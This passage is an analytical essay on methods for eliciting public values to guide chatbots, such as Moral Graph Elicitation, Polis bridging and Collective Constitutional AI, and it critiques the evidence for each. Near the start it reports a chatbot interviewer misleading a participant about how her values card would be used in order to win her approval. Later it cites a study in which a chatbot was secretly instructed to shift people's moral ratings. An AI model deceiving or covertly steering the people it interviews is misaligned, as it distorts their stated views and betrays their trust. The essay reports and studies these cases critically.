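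Some of the changes began with the chatbot's paraphrases. She wrote about the Bible, which became "religious texts" in the chatbot's paraphrase and "religious beliefs" on the card. The chatbot's first reply introduced the idea of aligning actions with religion, and she used the word "aligned" only when answering a question that contained it. Neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned loyalty or blessing. The language model may have added them when it wrote the card, or the system may have matched her to a card from someone else's interview.

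The result is also vaguer than attentional policies should be. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" gives ChatGPT little guidance until someone specifies the beliefs. A Christian and a Muslim could both approve this line but look for different actions, so a system that compared only the wording might merge two values that fail the first test.

She noticed this problem herself. She first responded to the card with "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her personal values and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When she still said no, it told her that the purpose was to learn how ChatGPT should interact "with you specifically". She agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked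 her for submitting it. The published card doesn't include her condition.

The chatbot misled her. Its opening message had asked for help deciding how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. The cards feed a shared graph, and the Institute hoped to use it to train one model for people of every ideology and culture. The links in the graph specify the contexts where they apply, so the chatbot could at least have recorded her condition as a context. Instead, it got her to agree by describing a use the project didn't intend. Her approval is evidence of how she wants ChatGPT to treat her and other Christians, but she had refused to approve the card for everyone else.

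### How much do AI interviewers influence the answers?

*SparkMe* (2026), an AI interviewing system, has a strict test under which a question is leading if it "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". Several of the chatbot's messages in the abortion interview would fail this test. It asked the interviewee for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her, which presupposes that there was one, and it suggested that part of what she valued was "maturation and reflection". Some of this is hard to avoid, because interviewers have to restate an answer in their own words to check that they have understood it.

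Other AI interviewers behave similarly. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice-based chatbot interview 15 university students about their use of AI, then classified each of its 428 turns. Only 4.9% of the turns asked for an example or more detail about a student's answer, while 34.1% acknowledged or restated an answer. Many acknowledgments also praised or judged the answer. The researchers had told the chatbot to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had more than one, and students often answered only the first. In the abortion interview, five of the chatbot's six follow-up messages before the card contained two questions.

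Zhang and colleagues gave their chatbot simple instructions to see how it would behave without much tuning, so a more carefully designed interviewer might do better. Students felt that the chatbot was listening when it paraphrased what they had said, a finding that would apply to a better interviewer too. But paraphrasing can also easily put the interviewer's words into people's answers.

People may accept an inaccurate paraphrase, too. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) ran an online survey experiment with 1,800 Americans. For one group, a chatbot sorted each open-ended answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. When people explained their view of the economy, they confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, but human coders who later read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67%. Across all the questions, people's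 confirmation rates were about 20 percentage points higher than the coders' agreement rates.

People chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it was the right category for 10–40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes. Errors caused by this bias may often be small, because people who did reject a category usually picked a similar one. Some of the difference may also come from coders misreading answers, since people know what they meant better than coders do.

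A values card is probably harder to reject than a category such as "inflation". A category is easy to check, but a card contains several general statements, most of which sound admirable. The card also comes after a long conversation with a polite interviewer, who offers no other card.

AI interviewers do get people to say more. In another group, Barari and colleagues had the chatbot ask a follow-up question after each open-ended answer. On opinion questions, the combined answers were more specific and more likely to include reasons than answers typed into an ordinary survey box. The survey took about six minutes instead of three, and people were slightly more likely to quit after the first follow-up.

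The comparison with human interviewers is less certain. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat about getting help with their studies, with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human. Interviews typically lasted just under half an hour in both groups, but the AI asked 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. Two raters judged how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The AI interviews averaged 3.6 and the human ones 3.8. This difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students in the AI group skipped questions, and nobody in the human group did.

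Values cards need specific answers, since a vague answer can't show what someone attends to. Guven and colleagues used a small language model, so their results may understate what current AI interviewers can do. But the results may also overstate how well an interviewer would draw out values, because it is easier to recall asking a classmate for help than to describe what one notices when being honest. Their measures also wouldn't detect steering, since a student could give a detailed, relevant answer to a leading question.

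Even a long interview may not reach the criteria that people choose by. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewer asked ten open questions, each about a different psychological domain, and three to five follow-ups that quoted the participant's own words. Participants also answered questions about dilemmas. The paper concludes that interviews elicit people's traits but not their decision policies. Moral Graph Elicitation may do better because it asks about choices directly. In the abortion interview, however, the participant described criteria from a particular choice, but the final card reads more like a trait.

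Short chats also don't seem to change people's political positions easily. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans described their position on an issue they cared about. A language model summarized each position, and participants could edit the summary. They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards, they agreed with their summaries about as much as before, although some felt differently about the two parties.

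A chatbot probably won't change many people's views on abortion in fifteen minutes, but it can influence their values cards without doing so. Most people hold many values, and the interviewer's questions help determine which one they talk about. Similarly, a party cue changed the values that students in Cohen's study appealed to in their editorials.

### What a participant's approval can show

The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in its 2023 plan that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and produce cards that misrepresent people's positions, or even give people false values that serve whoever runs the system. The Institute has since written that its chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or finding a value that "just sounds good". The main protection is that participants can ask for changes to a card until they are satisfied, and almost all of them approved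 the result.

Asking people to approve a card catches some mistakes. The woman in the abortion interview saw at once that the card would apply to other religions, and she objected three times. But she didn't object to the card's mention of loyalty and blessing, which she had never brought up, or to its omission of her concern for other people's feelings. People notice a statement they disagree with more easily than an omission.

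The volunteer's "Yes exactly" also doesn't show that the card explains her first answer. She may value comfort, honesty and independence, and would then sincerely approve a card about any of them. Even if she asked for a flat refusal because of party loyalty, she could approve all three cards. Approval is better evidence that a person holds a value than that the value led to their preference.

Participants may simply like being listened to. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents thought an AI interview captured their views much better than a standard survey, but many of them still preferred the standard survey for next time. People can reasonably want to feel understood in a public process, but they can feel that way even when the interviewer has misunderstood them.

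Researchers could test the cards more directly. They could show each participant several cards on the same topic and see whether they recognize the one from their own interview. They could also interview the same person twice, with a chatbot that starts from personal history one day and from role models on another, and check whether both interviews lead to the same value. To test for party influence, they could tell a random subset of participants where their party stands before the interview. If the interview elicits values rather than party loyalty, these participants should produce the same kinds of cards as everyone else.

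## What did the trial with 500 Americans show?

Once the chatbot had produced a collection of values cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had to decide which card ChatGPT should follow when several applied. They asked participants which values were wiser and joined the cards into a network, the moral graph. They rejected a vote on favorite cards because different values suit different situations, and because a vote favors what most people already think over what some of them have learned.

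### How cards become a graph

Someone considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. This can happen because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B with something else important.

The crisis-line volunteer could have experienced both. At first she tried to reassure every caller, but she noticed that callers mostly calmed down when they felt heard, so she stopped trying to reassure them and listened for pauses. She may also have felt torn between honesty and comfort until she learned to notice when a caller was ready for hard news. If she had left the crisis line to take up painting, she would only have changed what she cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus" and don't count it as a gain in wisdom.

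People would find it hard to apply this definition to two cards on their own, so GPT-4 wrote stories to help them. It grouped cards that could plausibly be wiser versions of one another. For each pair, it worked out what both values were really about, what the second clarified about the first, and how the criteria on the first card would change. It then wrote a short story about someone who moved from the first value to the second.

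In the published example, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and happily spends hours reading about it. The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way.

Each participant read three stories related to their own value and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew a link from the first card to the second and labeled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.

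In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule, under which it dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the link should point the other way or if people's answers varied too much. Of 71 possible links with enough votes to consider, it dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper reports 100 links, so its graph probably includes some that had too few votes for the earlier one.

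To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that was designed to rank web pages. Each card passes part of its score along its links, so a link from a high-scoring card is worth more. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, so counting votes would produce a tie. With PageRank's usual setting, called a damping factor of 0.85, the scores are:

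B = s

A = s + 0.85 × B

D = s + 0.85 × A

The term s is a basic amount that every card receives. D has no outgoing link, so the algorithm spreads its weight evenly over all three cards as part of s. Since the scores must add up to 1, B gets about 0.18, A about 0.34 and D about 0.47. D scores highest because it improves on A, which in turn improves on B.

The calculation assumes that D is also wiser than B, although nobody compared them, and this could be wrong. Curiosity might improve on discipline because it motivates a child better, and protecting his sleep might improve on curiosity because it stops him from reading about planets until two in the morning. But discipline would also have got him to bed, so protecting his sleep might not improve on discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption needs more research.

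A single link can also make a big difference. If D's only link came from A, A would need links from seven cards like B to overtake D. But the links in the trial depended on few votes. If 500 people judge three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links. If people voted by tossing a coin, at least ten out of 15 would vote yes about 15% of the time. Some links could therefore be due to chance, even if the overall pattern is real.

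### What participants thought of the process

The Institute ran the trial in 2023 with funding from OpenAI. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose a question about abortion, parenting or the January 6th riot, and typically finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and only one small cycle, a chain of links that leads back to its starting point and so has no wisest card. The researchers ignored the links in that cycle.

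| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt that their card represented them well after the system merged duplicates | 95% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Found that the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

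For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises on Polis, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants, also representative of the United States. One repeated an earlier project in which Anthropic asked the public for rules for its chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues report that Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question.

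The comparison doesn't show which part of the method people liked. Its participants had a personal conversation, received a card about themselves and read stories, while people on Polis voted on a list of statements. Some may just have enjoyed the attention. A third group that talked to the chatbot and then voted on ordinary statements would have shown how much the cards and the graph contributed.

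None of the participants had used a chatbot trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has real consequences that some people dislike.

The researchers also looked for signs that the graph gives weight to experience. They found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them, or about 13. As more participants judged the stories, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

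The researchers had hoped for this effect, since nobody had told the system whose experience should count. But they tracked only one card in one scenario, and that card could also have risen because GPT-4 writes more persuasive stories about autonomy than about, for example, religious duty.

### Did the process remove ideology?

Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Moral Graph Elicitation filters out preferences that come from ideological affiliation. The trial provides only weak evidence for this.

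A language model rated each participant's first answer from 1 to 5 for how ideologically motivated it was. Its instructions were to look for repeating political slogans while ignoring the specific question, making strong judgments about other people's lives, and trying to persuade the reader. Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and participants' answers to a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

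The ratings are a poor measure of loyalty. The volunteer might write, "It's cruel to leave a frightened girl alone, and anyone who does it should be ashamed." She could get a high rating for judging other people strongly, even though she formed her view by answering calls. The party supporter might write, "This is a private matter, so a chatbot should probably stay out of it." He could get a low rating even though he took his view from his party. The instructions also don't match the researchers' own definition of an ideological statement as one that justifies a social order or political arrangement.

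A better rating wouldn't solve the problem, because the survey question measures satisfaction. The researchers thought strongly ideological people might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them, and the results suggest that most didn't. But the party supporter could be just as satisfied with a card that restated his party's position in gentler words. With almost nine in ten people satisfied, there is also little dissatisfaction for ideology to explain.

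In criticizing methods that record values as ordinary text, Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that a user's satisfaction may come from accurate elicitation or from subtle manipulation, "with no clear way to tell the difference". A values card has more structure, but satisfaction with it is no easier to interpret.

A more direct test would be to guess each participant's party from their first answer, then from their card. If the interview removes party loyalty, party should be harder to guess from the cards. Bland wording would also make it harder, so researchers would need to check that the cards still reveal other differences between people, such as whether they have children. The Institute has released data from the trial, so someone may be able to run this test without a new trial.

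The trial also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants saw six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to use in their own scenario. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. They may be right, since listening before giving advice would help a worried parent as much as a pregnant girl. But a vague card would also fit all three scenarios. And the system picked the six cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so the cards from other scenarios were already likely to seem relevant.

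The result is also a little surprising if values depend as much on context as the researchers argue. One might expect a card from the abortion scenario to suit the pregnant girl better than a card about rioters' weapons. The researchers could reply that some contexts, such as a user in distress, come up in many scenarios. Participants left out most of the cards they saw, so they weren't approving everything. The researchers could learn more by mixing in some deliberately vague cards, such as "choices that feel right to the user". If participants chose these as often as the real ones, the equal percentages would be weak evidence about people's values.

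### Did people prefer the winning value to their own?

The most striking claim in the 2024 paper is that people whose value lost came to endorse the value that won. The claim depends on a figure of 89%, which the two papers describe in four different ways.

| Where the figure appears | What 89% of people agreed with |
|---|---|
| Main text of the 2024 paper | Their own value had ended up in a fair position |
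| Abstract of the 2024 paper | The final graph was fair, even if their value did not win |
| Appendix to the 2024 paper | The winning value deserved to come ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2025 | The process and its output were both fair |

The researchers showed each participant their own card beside two neighboring cards, one voted wiser by other people and one voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position. Only the main text explains this question, but the appendix refers back to that part of the paper, so it seems to use the same answers.

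Those answers don't support the appendix's claim. A participant could accept her card's position as an accurate result of the voting and still want ChatGPT to follow her card, just as a losing candidate can agree that the count was fair and still think she would have done a better job. Also, the card that others had voted wiser was only a neighbor of hers, not necessarily the overall winner.

The woman in the published abortion interview was in a part of the graph where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this card, ChatGPT would consider the user's relationship with their faith and their conscience. With a Muslim user, that could mean encouraging a religion other than the woman's, which she had refused to allow even under her own card. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report what she thought of the winning card, and they give no separate figure for people whose first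 answers seemed ideological.

Elsewhere in the paper, they also suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than themselves, partly because participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs. The participants' votes on the stories provide some evidence of that endorsement, but the 89% figure does not. A simple test would be to show people their own card and the winning one, without revealing which won, and ask which ChatGPT should use.

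### Why did Republicans and Democrats agree?

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that when a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values, both often judged some third value wiser than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues offer three explanations for such agreement. People who seem to disagree about values may only disagree about slogans, their values may apply in different contexts, or a third value may balance two that do conflict.

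If none of these resolved a conflict, the researchers left it out of the graph, which happened about 4% of the time. So the graph shows agreement partly because it contains only the comparisons people agreed on. But people didn't accept every comparison. In the parenting scenario, they judged curiosity wiser than discipline, but judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other.

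The Institute found its examples by searching the data for them, and its report doesn't compare how many it found with how many would be expected by chance. With 500 people and 85 values, some Republicans and Democrats would agree on a third value even if party had nothing to do with how they voted.

A rival explanation is that the language model, GPT-4, obscured the conflict. It wrote the cards, helped to merge similar ones, selected the pairs and wrote every story. To prepare a story, it first identified what both values were really about, which assumes that they share a purpose. Two people who want incompatible things could then agree on a card or a story without resolving their disagreement.

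The astronomy story, for example, is about discovering a hobby and doesn't mention a child. A father could easily agree that the narrator has become wiser but still think the boy in the parenting scenario needs firm rules. Yet his vote would help create a link that favors curiosity over discipline in ChatGPT's advice to parents.

GPT-4 could just as easily have written a story with the opposite lesson, in which the narrator takes up astronomy, the guitar and Italian, and gives up each within a month. Then a neighbor persuades her to practice the guitar for half an hour every evening, and by spring she can play her mother's favorite song. If the same people thought she had become wiser too, their answers would reflect the quality of the stories more than the values in them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They hope to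 replace the invented stories with real ones that users tell in their chats.

Other experiments show that language models can influence moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then had the participants discuss some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

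When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral chats. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, so their opinions of the chatbots didn't show that one had influenced them.

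The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. A chatbot that argues back is also probably more persuasive than a short story. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a model could lead people towards opposite conclusions about which value is wiser, depending on the story it wrote.

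A chatbot can also influence people without being instructed to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. Others read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same models.

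On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who had only read the text. The shift was small to moderate and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. In Moral Graph Elicitation, people approve their cards and judge the stories within minutes of talking to the chatbot, when such an effect would be strongest.

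However, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the chats made people's values or advice more alike. This is evidence against one version of the rival explanation, that talking to a chatbot leads everyone to think the same way. It doesn't rule out the version in which the agreement comes from the model's text. Rahman's participants wrote their own advice and answered a fixed questionnaire, while participants in the moral graph trial approved cards and judged stories that were both written by a model. Those cards could look alike even if the participants' views stayed as far apart as before.

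Researchers could compare the two explanations by randomly changing who writes the cards and how the stories end.

| Change to the trial | If people's values really converge | If the model smooths conflict away |
|---|---|---|
| People write the cards themselves | Republicans and Democrats still agree on third values | Much of the agreement disappears |
| The story runs in the opposite direction | Most people reject it | Many people accept it too |
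| People compare actual replies to the pregnant girl | Both sides choose replies based on the winning card | The two sides choose different replies |

Asking people to write their own cards wouldn't settle the question alone, because some would write slogans and appear to disagree more than they do. Comparing replies is more informative, because people can agree on a general card and still disagree about what ChatGPT should reply. For example, Republicans and Democrats might both approve of helping the girl reflect on her faith but disagree about whether ChatGPT should give her a clinic's phone number.

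Both explanations could be partly true. Parents in both parties may learn from experience that curiosity works better than pressure, while the agreement about abortion may depend on cards that leave out whether abortion is wrong.

### What followed the trial

In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second graph with 100 scenarios instead of three and participants from around the world. It then wanted to train a version of ChatGPT on this graph and test whether people preferred that version. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their paper in 2024, they were training a model on what they called a new, larger moral graph. They also noted that the method might work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

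The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't seem to have run the larger trial with people. Its list of posts up to February 2026 includes no second graph of this kind, and in 2025 Edelman and colleagues still described scaling the method to larger and more diverse populations as an open question. The Institute's project list includes a proposal for a moral graph about housing policy in San Francisco and talks with groups interested in peacebuilding, but neither had funding. The same list describes the larger graph as "synthetic", meaning that a language model generates the material instead of people.

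In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for this work, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by paid crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, the developers trained a small open model from Meta on artificial conversations about harmful, difficult or exploratory questions. For each conversation, a language model identified what was important to attend to and wrote a reply based on it. The finished model marks the parts of its replies that a particular value inspired, so users can see which consideration led to which sentence.

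The release shows that developers can train a model to use values in the format of the cards. But the values came from a language model rather than the 500 Americans, so the release doesn't test whether a graph made by people leads to better replies. The model card mentions no accompanying paper and reports no comparison by users. Klingefjord's final report on the grant gives no results from the crowd workers.

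## Can voting rules and group discussion filter out partisan answers?

Moral Graph Elicitation tries to find the values behind partisan answers by interviewing people one at a time. Other methods let people vote or talk much as they normally would, without asking for their values, and rely on a counting rule or the conversation itself to weaken answers that come from party loyalty.

### How Polis ranks statements

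Klingefjord and colleagues compared their method with Polis, a platform where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on one another's statements. Polis ranks statements by their support across opposed groups, which is called bridging. Simply adding up the votes would let the largest group win every time.

The software finds the groups from the votes, without any information about who belongs to which party. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains that it first fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces each person's votes to a point on a flat map, so that people who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters.

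For each cluster, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement. The formula appears in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate from being extreme when there are few votes. With no votes, the estimate is 1/2, and after a single "agree" it is 2/3 instead of 1. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates to get the statement's score.

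Suppose a conversation has one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total votes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 2 | 78 | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| B | 52 | 13 | 65 | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |

A wins on votes, but B wins on bridging because about 65% of each group supports it. The bridging score is roughly the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree. This gives each member of the small group much more influence than a member of the large group. One more supporter in the small group would raise A's score by 0.04, compared with less than 0.002 for one more in the large group.

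### What bridging can't tell apart

If the party supporter's side is the larger group, bridging will probably drop his statement that chatbots should refuse to discuss abortion. But the rule uses only votes, so it treats statements with the same votes alike, whatever the reasons behind them. The table uses the same two groups.

| Why people vote as they do | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Bridging score |
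|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group's party supports the statement and the other party opposes it | 76 | 2 | 0.13 |
| The larger group has a moral conviction that the smaller group rejects | 76 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both parties' leaders support the statement | 72 | 18 | 0.77 |
| Both groups expect a benefit that won't happen | 72 | 18 | 0.77 |
| Both groups share a value | 72 | 18 | 0.77 |

So bridging removes the effect of loyalty only where loyalty divides people. If both parties' leaders endorsed the same rule for chatbots, their followers could vote it to the top without having thought about it. Bridging would also probably drop the nurse's sincere view that the state should pay for health care. Blair and colleagues accept this limit in their own proposed bridging measures, which combine ideological distance, strategic voting and other sources of disagreement into one signal.

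There is still a good reason to drop divisive statements from the rules for a chatbot that everyone uses, since it may be unfair to impose a rule on a side that rejects it. But this fairness argument applies to sincere convictions as much as to borrowed ones.

Bridging can also miss partisan answers if the clusters don't match the parties. In a conversation about AI, the main split might be between people who enjoy new technology and people who distrust it, with Democrats and Republicans in both groups. A statement that Republicans supported and Democrats opposed could then get similar support in each cluster, and its score wouldn't show that it had divided the parties. Another platform, Remesh, usually starts with groups the organizers choose, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. Organizers who want to reduce party influence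 could use parties as the groups.

Blair and colleagues show how much a candidate's ranking can depend on using a single set of clusters. They applied Polis's rule to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval and supporters across the political spectrum, but Polis's rule ranked him 11th out of 12. Their alternative splits voters once for each of the other candidates, into those who approve of that candidate and those who don't. It checks how well Bayrou does in both groups and averages the results. He came first under both of the measures they built this way.

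Missing votes make the problem worse. When the researchers randomly hid more than half of the French votes, Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable, while their own ranking changed little. In the public Polis datasets they looked at, people had typically voted on only about 15% of the statements.

### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had often submitted nonsense.

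The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the conversation. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers took the statements with the highest bridging scores until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number of ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude, to make training more likely to work. The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to score that high, so statement B from the earlier example would have fallen well short.

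After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. They rewrote each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". To train a model, they had another model use these instructions to choose between replies. They also trained a model the same way using the constitution written by Anthropic's staff instead.

Huang and colleagues found high agreement on most statements and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides", but their results don't show this. They didn't break the votes down by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons, and they didn't select participants by party, so we can't tell whether the two opinion groups resemble Democrats and Republicans. The statements also appeared without party labels, and participants might have agreed less if they had known where politicians stood.

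The public constitution leaves out some real disagreements. One statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the opinion groups didn't agree on them. Many people care about each of these principles for its own sake. A chatbot giving advice about vaccination, for example, may have to weigh one against the other, and the constitution doesn't help it do so.

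### Are the surviving principles too vague?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this process finds agreement on arbitrary comments instead of values. Their examples include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people could agree that a chatbot should be fun even if one wants jokes and the other wants a good conversation about chess.

Neither of those two examples is in the final constitution. The statement about advice failed because too few people agreed with it, and none of the 75 principles mentions fun. But the objection does apply to several principles that survived, under which the model should choose the response that has "the most good qualities", or is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Almost nobody could vote against these, which helps explain their high scores, and a model learns very little from them. Other principles are much more specific,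 such as those about asking for clarification when a question is unclear or adapting to people with disabilities.

A specific principle can still go wrong when nobody has said where it applies. One principle is to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the other model wrote one. The people who voted for this principle may have been thinking of threats or disturbing behavior, and might have been happy to let someone have a ghost story if they wanted one. An interviewer could have asked them, but a vote to agree doesn't show what situation the voter had in mind.

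Huang and colleagues wanted a model whose behavior is consistent with the public's preferences, so their case for the method doesn't depend on finding people's deepest values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, Anthropic points out that its own employees had written the existing constitution, which gave them an outsized role in choosing Claude's values. A public vote gives outsiders a say, and bridging stops a majority from simply overruling everyone else. The principles are also in plain language, so people can read them and object.

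The model trained on the vague principles still did about as well as the other one on tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less social bias in all nine categories measured, including disability. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less similar to those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People on both sides may want that from a chatbot, but it avoids their disagreement.

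The researchers also accept much of the criticism. They had left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. People may also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, so the researchers suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior and letting them discuss the statements.

### What OpenAI changed after asking the public

OpenAI used examples from the start in its ranking exercise, which compared people's choices with its written rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

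A reasoning model applied the Model Spec to the same replies, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so it could have predicted what people like even where the rules were unclear. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

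To turn the disagreements into new rules, a researcher read people's answers and then proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported each change. Models also proposed changes and tested whether these would bring the rankings closer to people's. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd, so a view held by only one political side would have been less likely to lead to a change.

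One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary, gives the old and new wording. The old rule already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new rule adds that this applies regardless of the topic or which politician, party or campaign the content is about. OpenAI (2025) included it in the October version of the Model Spec, with an example in which a user asks for a speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice and the model should write it.

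People could support this modest clarification for opposite reasons. A Democrat and a Republican may both want a chatbot that writes campaign speeches because each imagines a speech for their own candidate. To find out whether they value even-handedness, OpenAI could show each a persuasive speech for the other side and ask whether the chatbot should have written it.

OpenAI rejected two other proposals for the time being. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to individual users, but the company worried about large-scale political targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. Participants had judged one reply at a time and hadn't considered what would happen if millions of people received similar replies. Some might have changed their minds if OpenAI had explained the risk, since a person can want tailored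 answers and still oppose mass manipulation. But OpenAI didn't ask participants about its final proposals.

### Does discussion bring people closer to their values?

Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people that kind of chance to reconsider. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then meet, usually for a few days, to talk in moderated small groups and question experts with different views. At the end, they answer the survey again in private, and nobody asks the group to reach agreement.

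In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studied more than 500 registered American voters who spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. The parties moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republican support fell from 79% to 40% for a proposal to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States.

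The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused such a large change. But the weekend combined briefings, experts, moderators and conversations with strangers, so it is hard to know which of these mattered.

New information could explain much of the change. A Republican who learned how long legal applications take might drop the proposal while still caring as much about people obeying the law. He would have changed his mind about how to achieve that goal, which fits Tappin and McKay's finding that information about a policy weakens the effect of party cues. Conformity could also have played a part, since after three days with people the proposal would hurt, some participants may have felt uncomfortable supporting it, even on a private form.

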